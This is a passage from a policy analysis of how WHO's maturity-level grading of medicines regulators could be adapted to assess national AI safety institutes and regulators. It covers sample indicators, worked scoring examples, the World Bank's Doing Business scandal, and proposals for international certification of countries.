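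Lot release exists because two batches of a vaccine from the same factory can differ. Testing every copy of an AI model would be pointless, so the nearest equivalent is to test each update. WHO runs a network that encourages countries to rely on each other's lot release instead of repeating tests. WHO reports that 57 member states took part in one of its meetings. Countries that import AI models could reasonably rely on each other's tests of updates in the same way.

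Authorisation is the hardest function to handle, since few countries besides China have anything close to it. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approval regulation for the most advanced models, but lists three urgent steps and four more that governments should pursue before they apply it. A framework that required authorisation for level 2 would keep nearly every country at level 1 for lacking a policy that even its advocates consider premature.

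### How AI differs from medicines

A pharmacopoeia is a published collection of test methods and limits for medicines, so any competent laboratory can check a syrup against the limit for diethylene glycol. AI testers have no comparable limit for how much help a model may give with a cyberattack. The World Internet Conference notes that the same model may get different verdicts under different risk categories, benchmarks and attack exercises. It recommends that testers assess a model's harmful abilities separately from the risk that remains once safeguards are on, which would remove one common source of disagreement.

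This matters for grading because WHO bases its requirements on published guidelines, but the AI institutes' network did not complete its first common testing guidance until July 2026.

Models also change after release, sometimes every few weeks. Medicines change too, though less often, and Reddy's slides include a requirement for guidelines on "variations", meaning changes to an approved medicine. The guidelines must identify which changes need approval in advance and which the company only has to report. An AI authority could publish a similar list, requiring advance approval for new weights or access to new tools, and only a report for minor changes to the interface. Open-weight models are harder to deal with, because a developer cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

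Schwab and colleagues point out that the most capable models come mostly from the United States and China. Most countries therefore have no leading developer to inspect. An authority in a country with leading developers deals with the same few companies year after year and may recruit from them. It also builds up a record slowly, since inspecting three developers once a year would give an assessor only six inspections to review after two years.

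Medicines regulators and AI safety bodies both hold secrets, but those of medicines regulators are mostly commercial. WHO can sign a confidentiality agreement with the regulator and exchange documents through a secure website. A test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon may involve state secrets, which few governments would show to experts from other countries on those terms. Assessors could still read the written procedures and older case files. The published result would have to state which work they had not seen, or readers might assume the grade covered it.

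Finally, an AI developer that turns inspectors away has no licence to lose, unlike a drug manufacturer. It risks only whatever penalty the law sets, so the framework would need to check penalties and powers of access more closely than WHO does.

### Grading procedures before the science settles

Supporters of a framework could reply that it does not need agreed technical standards. The four maturity levels came from a general management standard, and assessors can check whether a body writes down its methods, follows them, keeps records and learns from mistakes. On this view, governments should start grading procedures now and add technical requirements later.

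The British institute's incident supports this argument. Its faults included badly written instructions, no live monitoring, and a decision about internet access that staff had not reconsidered quickly enough. An assessor could have found all three without knowing what level of danger justifies stopping an AI model.

In joint tests by the institutes' network, however, AI judges often disagreed with human ones. An institute could document its use of an AI judge, apply it the same way every time and train its staff to use it, and still get many verdicts wrong. Under a framework that scored only procedures, the institute would get credit for consistency even if it kept making the same mistakes.

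Assessors could solve part of this problem without an agreed standard by requiring each body to show that its method works, for example by comparing a sample of automated verdicts with human ones. WHO asks medicines laboratories seeking its recognition about their participation in proficiency testing, in which several laboratories analyse the same sample and compare results. AI testers could do this with a model containing hidden flaws. Good results would show that a body can find known problems, but not where to set the limit for an acceptable model.

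WHO's rules offer a possible compromise. In its "rapid benchmarking", WHO can assess some functions only up to level 2 and others up to level 3. An AI framework could similarly cap its assessment of model testing at level 2 until common standards exist. Under the lowest-level rule, however, no country could then get above level 2 overall, so the framework would have to leave testing out of the overall level or publish no overall level.

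Good procedures inside government may also fail to reach the public. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026) makes this criticism of a widely used maturity model for national cybersecurity. It argues that such models assess the state's capacity but not whether that capacity reaches households, and that newer AI indices are adopting the same approach. Assessors of an AI safety body could partly address this by gathering some evidence outside it, from hospitals, banks and members of the public who have tried to report a problem.

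### Four sample sub-indicators

The four sub-indicators below are this reference's own illustration. No organisation uses them. They follow the pattern of WHO's fact sheets.

| Subject and level | Requirement | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing, level 3 | Staff can plan, run and interpret tests or inspections without the developer's help | Full-time equivalent staff, with loans marked; declarations of interest; three case files; results from testing a model with hidden flaws |
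| Legal powers, level 2 | A law in force defines the models and companies it covers, and lets an authority demand information, test models, and restrict or stop them | The law and its definitions; written procedures; records of requests, orders and penalties |
| Inspection, level 3 | An authority inspects organisations' security, records and control of AI agents, chooses cases by risk, and follows up faults | The annual plan and the visits that took place; reports; proof of corrections; an inspection that assessors watch |
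| Vigilance, level 3 | An authority collects reports of harm and near misses from developers, businesses and the public, looks for patterns and acts on them | Reporting channels; the database; numbers of users; the authority's files on five incidents reported in the press |

| | Not implemented | Ongoing | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing | Nobody can do the work | Staff do some of it and depend on developers for the rest | Staff can do all of it but have completed fewer than three cases | Staff have completed at least three cases, under two or more team leaders |
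| Legal powers | No law or bill | A bill, or a law with only some of the powers | All powers in force, but officials have not used or rehearsed them | All powers in force, and officials have used or rehearsed each one |
| Inspection | No inspections and no plans for any | Draft procedures, or written questions only | First inspections complete, but no follow-up | At least two rounds, with checks that organisations corrected their faults |
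| Vigilance | No way to report | Some channels missing, or nobody analyses reports together | Everything in place, but no example of a pattern that led to action | At least two examples, from first report to action |

The scale measures experience in completed cases instead of years. WHO's manual allows this, since an authority can show full implementation over a period of time or by repeating a process. Rwanda's assessors required two years of records, which would exclude a new AI body however many models it had tested. A body could reach three cases by choosing easy ones, so the assessors should pick which case files they review.

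The staffing requirement is about staff members' abilities rather than their number. Prabhakar and colleagues would give a government credit for a written plan to recruit and train experts, but this framework gives no credit for a plan alone. The condition about two team leaders is a rough check on whether the work would continue if the best person left.

The wording on legal powers mentions definitions because Schwab and colleagues found that three-quarters of the binding instruments in their study of twenty jurisdictions did not define general-purpose AI. A developer could dispute whether such a law covered its model. Rehearsals count as well as real use because otherwise an authority might have to withdraw a model from sale just to improve its score.

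Assigning this requirement to level 2 is as much a political choice as a technical one. A country without the legal powers could not get past level 1 for the function concerned, whereas assigning the requirement to level 3 would let the country reach level 2 without them. People who believe that voluntary testing works well would want the requirement at level 3, and people who distrust developers would want it at level 2. WHO's experience cannot settle this, because medicines regulators had legal powers long before anyone graded them.

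The EU AI Office would score "ongoing" for inspection on the evidence available in late November 2026, since it had publicly used its powers only to send written questions. The World Internet Conference suggests that inspection records include items such as the scope of each test, the risks that remain and a date for review. An assessor could use these to check whether an authority had followed up a fault or only noted it.

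The vigilance requirement is the furthest from current practice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends collecting reports from both developers and the businesses and people who use their models, as other industries do. But *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds no agreement on how to analyse AI incidents or compare them over time. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) offers a reporting template, but only as a starting point for common rules. An assessor could check whether an authority looks for patterns, but would have little basis for judging how well it does so.

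User numbers would let an authority compare rates of harm instead of raw counts. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes sorting types of harm into phases, such as rare, rapidly spreading, or established and uncontrolled. It lists better usage data among the method's requirements. Developers hold most of that data, so an authority might need legal powers to get it.

The five incidents reported in the press test the whole system. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) treats incidents as stress tests of the rules, because earlier research rarely examined whether legal duties took effect when an AI system caused harm. An assessor would choose the five cases and ask when the authority learned of each one and what it did. If the authority had heard of only one, having a reporting form would be little evidence that the system works.

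### Two invented bodies

Suppose an institute has excellent testers but no legal powers, and a regulator in another country has strong legal powers but few experts. To keep the arithmetic simple, assessors grade only three functions: model testing, inspection and vigilance. Each has as many requirements at each level as its counterpart in WHO's framework, with laboratory testing as the counterpart of model testing. The example also assumes that standards for model testing are settled enough to use all four levels.

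| Function | Requirements at levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Institute: fully met | Institute's level | Regulator: fully met | Regulator's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 2, 2, 18, 6 | 2, 2, 18, 5 | 4 | 2, 2, 6, 0 | 2 |
| Inspection | 3, 2, 13, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 3, 2, 12, 0 | 3 |
| Vigilance | 5, 3, 14, 4 | 5, 3, 13, 0 | 3 | 5, 3, 13, 0 | 3 |
| Total | 80 | 48 | 1 | 48 | 2 |

The institute is working on its last testing requirement and on the one requirement it lacks for level 3 in vigilance. It has started no work in inspection. The regulator is working on every level 3 requirement it has not finished, and neither body has started the other level 4 requirements.

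The institute reaches level 4 in testing because it fully meets all 22 requirements at the first three levels and five of the six at level 4, more than the necessary 80%. In vigilance it meets 13 of the 14 level 3 requirements, or 93%, which is enough for level 3. But it is only at level 1 in inspection, so it is at level 1 overall under the lowest-level rule.

The regulator meets only six of the 18 level 3 requirements for testing, far below the required 90%, so testing stays at level 2 and sets the regulator's overall level. Its inspection function reaches level 3 with 12 of 13 requirements fully met. All requirements count equally towards the thresholds, so the remaining one could be the staffing requirement. In that case, inspection would be at level 3 even though the inspectors still depended on the developer to explain what they were looking at.

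The two bodies each fully meet 48 of 80 requirements, but the regulator is rated one level higher. Suppose the assessors mark inspection "not applicable" for the institute because the law never gave it that job. Its rating then depends only on testing and vigilance, which are at levels 4 and 3. Without any change in its work, the institute rises from level 1 to level 3, above the regulator, and the share of applicable requirements it fully meets rises from 60% to 89%.

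WHO's manual lets assessors mark some of a function's requirements as not applicable, but never all of them, so they cannot exclude a whole function. That rule would not be enough on its own. If assessors kept only one inspection requirement, such as a policy on confidential documents that the institute already had, the institute could not fail the inspection function. An AI framework would therefore need fact sheets that rule out "not applicable" for important requirements, as WHO's framework does for independence from industry.

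WHO and a country can also agree in advance to leave out a whole function, as they did with lot release in Tanzania, and this has the same effect on the result. But a function should be left out only when the country has no need for it. The institute's country may well need someone to inspect AI developers or the businesses that use their models, so an assessment should expose the lack of a law as a weakness.

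### What to grade, and for which countries

One remedy is to grade the national system as a whole. If the two invented bodies were in the same country, the institute's testing would be at level 4, and the regulator's inspection and the country's vigilance would both be at level 3. The country would be at level 3 overall, although neither body reaches that level on its own unless some functions are left out of its assessment.

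This result is fair only if the two bodies work together. An institute could find that a model was dangerous and have no quick way to tell the regulator, or the regulator could decline to act on a test that its own staff did not understand. A national grade would need an extra requirement to cover such failures, such as a time limit for passing on urgent findings and proof that the regulator responded to them.

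A country with only the institute would receive a national grade of level 1. That grade would accurately describe the country's oversight but misrepresent the institute. Britain is the obvious real example. Rost rates the British institute's resilience as "strained", partly because it has no legal basis. Its testing software, Inspect, is freely available and would survive a reorganisation, but Rost considers such tools only partial protection if nobody has the authority to act on their results.

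Publishing a profile by function would show both facts. The institute's profile would be 4 for testing, 1 for inspection and 3 for vigilance, and the regulator's would be 2, 3 and 3. Another government that wanted to rely on the institute's tests could look at its level for testing and ignore its level for inspection. WHO already reports function levels to countries, so this needs no new method. The drawbacks are that governments can advertise their best level and omit their worst, and that ministers get no single target.

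The remaining remedy is to set separate scopes for countries that host developers of the most advanced models and countries that only import them. WHO set a precedent by grading medicines and vaccine production separately. Under its manual, a country that has no drug factories and does no inspections abroad can also leave out factory inspections, but its inspectors must still check warehouses, transport and clinical trials where these apply.

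| Subject | Host country | Importing country |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Dangerous abilities before release | Local languages and uses; staff who can judge foreign test reports |
| Inspection | Developers' security, records and control of agents | Banks, hospitals and public bodies that use the models |
| Vigilance | Reports from home and abroad | Local harm, with serious cases passed to the host country |
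| Legal powers | Stopping or restricting a release | Restricting use within the country |

This would not make it easy for the institute to reach level 3. If its country imported all its advanced models, the assessment would leave out developer inspections, but someone would still have to inspect the organisations using the models. A banking or health regulator might already do this, and the national system could then get credit for it. If nobody did, the country would stay at level 1.

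Separate scopes would also set more realistic goals for poorer countries. WHO accepts that some countries may never reach level 3 in every function. It advises them to focus on the most valuable functions, including vigilance and market surveillance, and to rely heavily on stronger authorities for the rest.

The boundary between importers and hosts would cause arguments. Developers in France and Canada are still below the frontier, but one large training run could make either country a host, with a much longer list of requirements to meet. Governments would therefore have a reason to claim that their countries only import models. One possible solution is to phase in the wider scope, starting when a domestic company announces a frontier model, so that inspectors are ready before it is finished.

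The three remedies work best together: a grade for the national system, a stated scope and a published profile. One country's result might be "level 3, importing scope". That result would still be incomplete, because good local oversight cannot make up for a host country that never inspects its developers. WHO's manual explains that a country at a low level can still ensure the quality of its medicines if it relies on systems at level 3 or 4. An importing country's AI grade would need a similar condition about the systems it relies on.

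## Who could run the assessments, and would the scores be believed?

No organisation yet grades AI safety bodies the way WHO grades medicines regulators. Several could try, but those with the most technical knowledge would often be judging themselves or their partners. The grades would also be harder to trust if they affected loans or trade, because governments might then push hard for better ones. The World Bank scrapped its best-known ranking in 2021 after investigators found improper changes to four countries' data.

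### Five ways to assess a country

Two of the best-known systems for assessing governments come from outside medicine. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member countries, audits how well each country oversees aviation. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) assesses countries' defences against money laundering and terrorist financing. The table compares them with gentler methods, including the Benchmarking of European Medicines Agencies (BEMA), in which agencies assess one another.

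| Method | Access to evidence | Publication | Main cost | After a poor result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Complete | The body decides | Its own staff's time | Nothing, unless someone follows up |
| Peer review (BEMA) | Files and interviews, by agreement | Usually private | Time of staff from other agencies | Advice from colleagues |
| Invited team (WHO) | Files, interviews and visits, by agreement | Levels 3 and 4; lower levels only if the country agrees | WHO pays for its team's travel; the country prepares the evidence | No recognition, but a plan for reform |
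| Audit that comes with membership (ICAO, FATF) | Files, interviews and visits | ICAO reports each country's compliance; FATF names weak countries | Permanent staff and repeated audits | Other countries may restrict flights or treat its banks with suspicion |
| Outside scoring | Public documents | The researchers decide | Researchers' time | Bad publicity |

An agency that assesses itself has the best access to the evidence but also the strongest reason to interpret it generously. Peer reviewers know from their own work where a regulator is likely to cut corners, but they may be lenient because colleagues will soon review their own agency.

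Making reviewers depend on the results can discourage leniency. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards organisation, runs peer reviews among the bodies that check whether products meet its standards. It also forbids countries to repeat each other's tests, according to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). A reviewer who is too lenient could therefore let badly tested equipment into their own country.

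ICAO's audits matter because governments act on them. ICAO cannot ground an airline, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. China and the EU have related policies. A poor result can also lead other countries to help. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, and France, Britain and Singapore hosted donated courses.

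FATF checks whether a country's laws exist and whether they work. Its method includes 11 outcomes an effective system should achieve, and FATF puts countries with weak measures on a "grey" or "black" list. Governments would first need to agree on such outcomes for an AI version.

Outside researchers can score a government without its permission, even one that would never invite an assessor, but they can't see what it keeps secret. Schwab and colleagues left defence and national security out of their study of twenty jurisdictions because many of the rules are unpublished, and an outsider can't tell an unpublished rule from a missing one. AI safety bodies are hard to assess for the same reason, since some of their most important tests concern weapons and cyberattacks.

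### What went wrong with Doing Business

For 17 years, the World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their governments made it to run a company. Leaders including David Cameron, Narendra Modi and Vladimir Putin based national targets on the ranking, according to the business news site Verdict. The Bank also made some loans conditional on a country improving its rank.

In August 2020 the World Bank disclosed irregularities in its Doing Business data. It reported corrections and the findings of an internal audit that December (World Bank, 2020), and in January 2021 it hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), examined improper changes to the data for China in the 2018 edition and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates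 and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition.

According to NorvanReports' *World Bank Group to discontinue 'Doing Business' report*, the changes for China appeared to result from two kinds of pressure. The first was pressure from the office of the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, to change the method so that China's score would rise, which the investigators presumed Kim had directed. The second, they concluded, was pressure on staff from the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, and an adviser to change particular data points. The Bank was then seeking more capital from its member countries, and China's support was important. Georgieva, who had moved to the International Monetary Fund by the time of the investigation, said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role, according to Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*. The Fund's board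 reviewed the matter and kept her as its head.

China came 78th in the published ranking, but the corrected data would have put it 85th. Azerbaijan came 34th instead of 28th because the report did not count some of its reforms.

On 16 September 2021, the World Bank announced the end of the *Doing Business* report and promised a new approach (World Bank, 2021). Eight days earlier, the Bank's evaluators had sent management a draft study of how the Bank used the report's indicators. Because the report had ended, they recast their recommendations as lessons for other indices, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*. The Bank also released a review of the method by outside experts. Its replacement index, Business Ready, first appeared in 2024. It scores public services and how efficiently businesses can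 operate, as well as the rules, and does not produce an overall ranking.

Publishing its method could not protect Doing Business from managers who could influence the data or change the method. WHO's rules could be even more sensitive to interference, because changing a single score can be enough to move a country from level 1 to level 2. An AI framework would need to record who changed each score, when and on what evidence, and let someone outside the organisation's management check that record.

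### Form without function

A score can mislead even when every entry is accurate. Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study why development projects fail, argue in *Building State Capability* (2017) that governments can copy the appearance of capable institutions without gaining their abilities. They call this isomorphic mimicry, after harmless animals that evolve to look like dangerous ones.

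The process they describe does not require anyone to lie. Donors and foreign governments want to see reform, and they can see new laws, agencies and organisation charts more easily than good work. A government that adopts these gains money and legitimacy. It then has less reason to try harder changes, because on paper it has already reformed. If outsiders keep rewarding appearances, its agencies can stay weak for decades even as their documents improve.

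Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock also warn against giving a new organisation more work than it can carry, because staff who cannot do everything may learn to go through the motions. They recommend starting with a problem that local officials want to solve, trying solutions and expanding those that work. A checklist of several hundred requirements encourages almost the opposite.

For an AI safety body, mimicry might mean having a director, a website, a testing policy copied from Britain and an incident-reporting form whose submissions nobody reads. A country with such a body would reach tier C for its regulators in the World Internet Conference's assessment just by having an institute. The four sample sub-indicators in the previous section would be harder to satisfy through mimicry, because full marks depend on what staff have done.

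Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021), in *AI Certification*, identify a similar failure in schemes that certify AI systems, organisations and professionals, where a certificate can become a symbol with too little practice behind it. They suggest that certifiers emphasise criteria that will last as the technology changes, such as ethics training for developers, and update the technical criteria more often. Durable criteria would save work, but training is very easy to do for show, because a certificate of attendance is no evidence that anyone made better decisions afterwards.

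A regulator usually needs a law before it can act, so a country with good laws and weak practice may be at an early stage of real reform. Rwanda's young regulator, for example, fully met nearly all the requirements on law but fewer than a third of those on monitoring its own work. A single assessment could not show whether practice would catch up, which is a good reason to repeat assessments and compare the results.

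### How WHO protects its grades

WHO's manual has safeguards against biased assessors and procedures that exist only on paper. Assessors must declare their interests and report any change. They act in a personal capacity, not for their employers. Anyone who has given the regulator technical support or advice should stay off the formal team, even if they work for WHO.

The country receives the list of assessors at least 30 working days before the visit. It can object to an outside expert because of a perceived conflict of interest, and WHO decides what to do. The right to object protects a regulator from an assessor with a grudge or a commercial interest, although a country could also use it to try to keep out a demanding assessor.

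The best protection against mimicry is that full marks require a record of consistent practice, and assessors periodically check whether the authority has maintained it. An authority can still follow a bad procedure for years, but together these rules make a show of reform harder to keep up.

A regulator that disagrees with a result from WHO headquarters can appeal. The relevant director should reply within 60 days and may consult a special committee. The manual gives no similar right to a patients' group or a foreign regulator that thinks a grade is too high. Errors that lower a grade are therefore more likely to be discovered than errors that raise it.

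WHO publishes results at levels 3 and 4 by prior agreement with the country. It keeps other material confidential, though it can share detailed findings with donors or other governments if the regulator consents. This confidentiality makes countries more willing to expose their weaknesses, but it also means that a country missing from the public list could have failed, kept a low result private or never applied.

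WHO has two potential conflicts of interest. It helps countries prepare and then grades them, so a good grade also reflects well on its own help. Keeping individual advisers off the formal team reduces this problem, but WHO as an organisation still has an interest in the result. WHO also acknowledges funding for the programme from several donors, including the US Food and Drug Administration, one of the regulators it has listed. There is no evidence that this money influenced a grade, but Doing Business shows why an assessor should not depend heavily on governments that care about the result.

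Open criteria help counter some of these suspicions. WHO considered about 1,100 comments while preparing the current tool, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Benchmarking Tool Made “More Transparent” In Evaluating Regulatory Authorities*. Mariângela Simão, then an assistant director-general, said that knowing the criteria in advance helps authorities get organised. Authorities can also learn from the criteria exactly what to imitate, so assessors of AI safety bodies should publish the requirements but keep any test that uses hidden flaws secret until it is over.

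### Candidates for assessing AI safety bodies

| Candidate | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A UN agency | Could include nearly every country | Needs a mandate from governments that disagree about AI |
| OECD | Experience of reviewing regulators | China is not a member |
| Institutes' network | Staff who test advanced models | Members would grade one another |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Includes many countries outside the network | New, and based in a country that it would have to assess |
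| Independent researchers | Can publish without governments' approval | No right to see confidential files |

Two UN agencies, WHO and ICAO, provide the closest precedents. A UN agency assessing AI safety bodies would still need technical staff, and its members would have to agree on what a good AI safety body does. UNESCO works closely with ministries on its readiness assessments, which improves its access to information but would make it awkward for UNESCO to deliver a harsh verdict.

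The OECD could adapt its reviews of economic regulators to assess AI safety bodies, and its members would probably accept this more easily than assessments by a new organisation. But a grade from a group that excludes China would be a weak basis for cooperation between the United States and China, and developing countries might see it as a judgement by richer ones.

The institutes' network has the people most likely to notice a badly designed test. But WHO doesn't let people assess a body they have advised, and the network's ten members work together so closely that this rule could exclude many of their staff. For example, if British staff had trained Kenya's testers, they could not join a team grading Kenya. Staff from the American testing centre would also be hard to accept as neutral assessors, because the centre has said it aims to advocate for US interests in the network.

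The Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization could reach countries that the network leaves out, but it is too new to have a record as an assessor. To earn trust abroad, it would have to be willing to publish an unfavourable result about China, just as an American-led organisation would about the United States.

The first large assessment of readiness for advanced AI already raises this concern. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance helped lead and write the World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries, including China, and one of its questions is whether a country has an AI safety institute. The listed contributors of content or comments include staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and foreign organisations such as the British Standards Institution, and one of the assessment's three leaders works at the University of Cambridge. A mixed group can catch errors,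 but there should still be a rule that nobody scores their own country, and it should apply equally to a British institute helping to score Britain.

Independent researchers could check any official assessor's work. If they found from public documents that a highly graded authority had never inspected anyone, the assessor would have to explain the grade. They could not replace the official team, because they would have no right to read case files or watch an inspection. They would also need funding, and grants from developers or governments could create the same conflict of interest.

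The most practical arrangement may be a permanent office that chooses the teams, keeps the records and borrows testers from countries with no stake in the result, with a separate panel to hear complaints from anyone. This would be slower and more expensive than letting the institutes grade each other, and governments would still have to let the teams in.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

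Trager and colleagues proposed a much more powerful system in 2023. An International AI Organization would certify countries and other jurisdictions that meet minimum standards of AI oversight, after checking whether each had adopted the standards and could enforce them. National regulators would continue to supervise companies.

In one version of the standards, a country would have to license three things:

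- the development and release of models trained with more than about 10²⁴ calculations
- the companies that train them
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips

The proposal's first threshold, given only as an example, is a tenth of the level at which the EU now presumes a model poses large-scale risks. Trager and colleagues expected such figures to need regular adjustment. A country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but would still have to impose any penalties itself.

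Countries in the scheme would enforce it through trade. If a company in an uncertified country trained a model and a manufacturer elsewhere built it into a phone, countries in the scheme could refuse to import the phone. They could also refuse to sell advanced chips to the uncertified country. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary from GovAI, the research centre where Trager worked, describes exclusion from valuable trade as the penalty for countries whose rules are too lax or unenforced.

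In the weaker version, each government decides whether to impose these restrictions, and many may prefer to leave that burden to others. The stronger version makes the restrictions a condition of certification. A government that refused to enforce them would lose its own certificate, so governments would normally enforce them.

Trager and colleagues cite research finding that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. This is encouraging, but it does not show that adding trade penalties to an unpopular agreement would make it work, because governments may be more willing to accept such penalties in treaties they already intend to keep.

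The proposal, two of whose authors worked at Microsoft, acknowledges several difficulties. Software is harder to stop at a border than an aircraft. Powerful governments have different interests, and some might use the organisation to learn rivals' technical secrets. If a major market left the stronger version, others might follow until little of it remained.

Letting each government supervise its own country's companies would protect many secrets, but the organisation would still have to judge whether those governments supervised them well. In AI, the case files that best show a regulator's skill may also describe how a model works or how to break its safeguards. Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from the International Atomic Energy Agency, such as private briefings for a few trusted officials, but accept that some governments would still refuse to share what they know.

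The trade penalties would also recreate the pressures on Doing Business at a much larger scale. Losing a certificate could cost a country billions of dollars, so its government would have a strong reason to press the organisation's managers for a different result. Assessors therefore need stronger protection under certification than under a voluntary scheme that only produces a development plan. There is a case for attaching penalties only after tests have shown that different teams reach similar results.

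### Why the United States or China would take part

The United States and China both have something to gain. Their developers want to sell abroad and would save money if one set of tests satisfied many governments. Each country also has reason to worry about accidents in the other. Trager and colleagues compare AI with nuclear power, where the disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima damaged public support for the industry far beyond the countries where they happened. An assessment could give officials in each country some evidence about whether the other enforces its own rules.

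Rival countries can accept common minimum standards, as they do in aviation. China recognises foreign flight crews' licences if they were granted under conditions that meet ICAO's standards, and the United States uses those standards to judge other countries' oversight. But the large powers broadly agree on what they want from aviation safety. In AI, each also wants to stay ahead of the others, and information that proves a model is safe may help a competitor build a better one.

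The White House has reportedly asked developers to withhold new models even from Britain, a close ally, so it would presumably be more reluctant still to let a team that included Chinese experts see American testers' files. China might object if the standards left out the political content that its own rules cover, but other governments would object to including it.

Trade penalties are also weakest against the countries that matter most. A small importer would struggle without American or Chinese technology, so excluding either country might hurt the importer more than the country it excludes. The United States and China could also assess others while refusing to be assessed themselves. The FAA runs its own assessments of foreign aviation oversight alongside ICAO's, and Trager and colleagues expect some governments with advanced AI to want a similar programme.

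A smaller group of countries may be able to start without waiting for everyone. Countries that mainly import AI could begin with vigilance and the supervision of local users, which would not require access to the most sensitive model tests. The United States and China might then join for particular functions, such as reporting serious incidents, if they got useful warnings from abroad in return. Each would have less reason to accept inspections of its leading developers until it believed that the other would accept them too.
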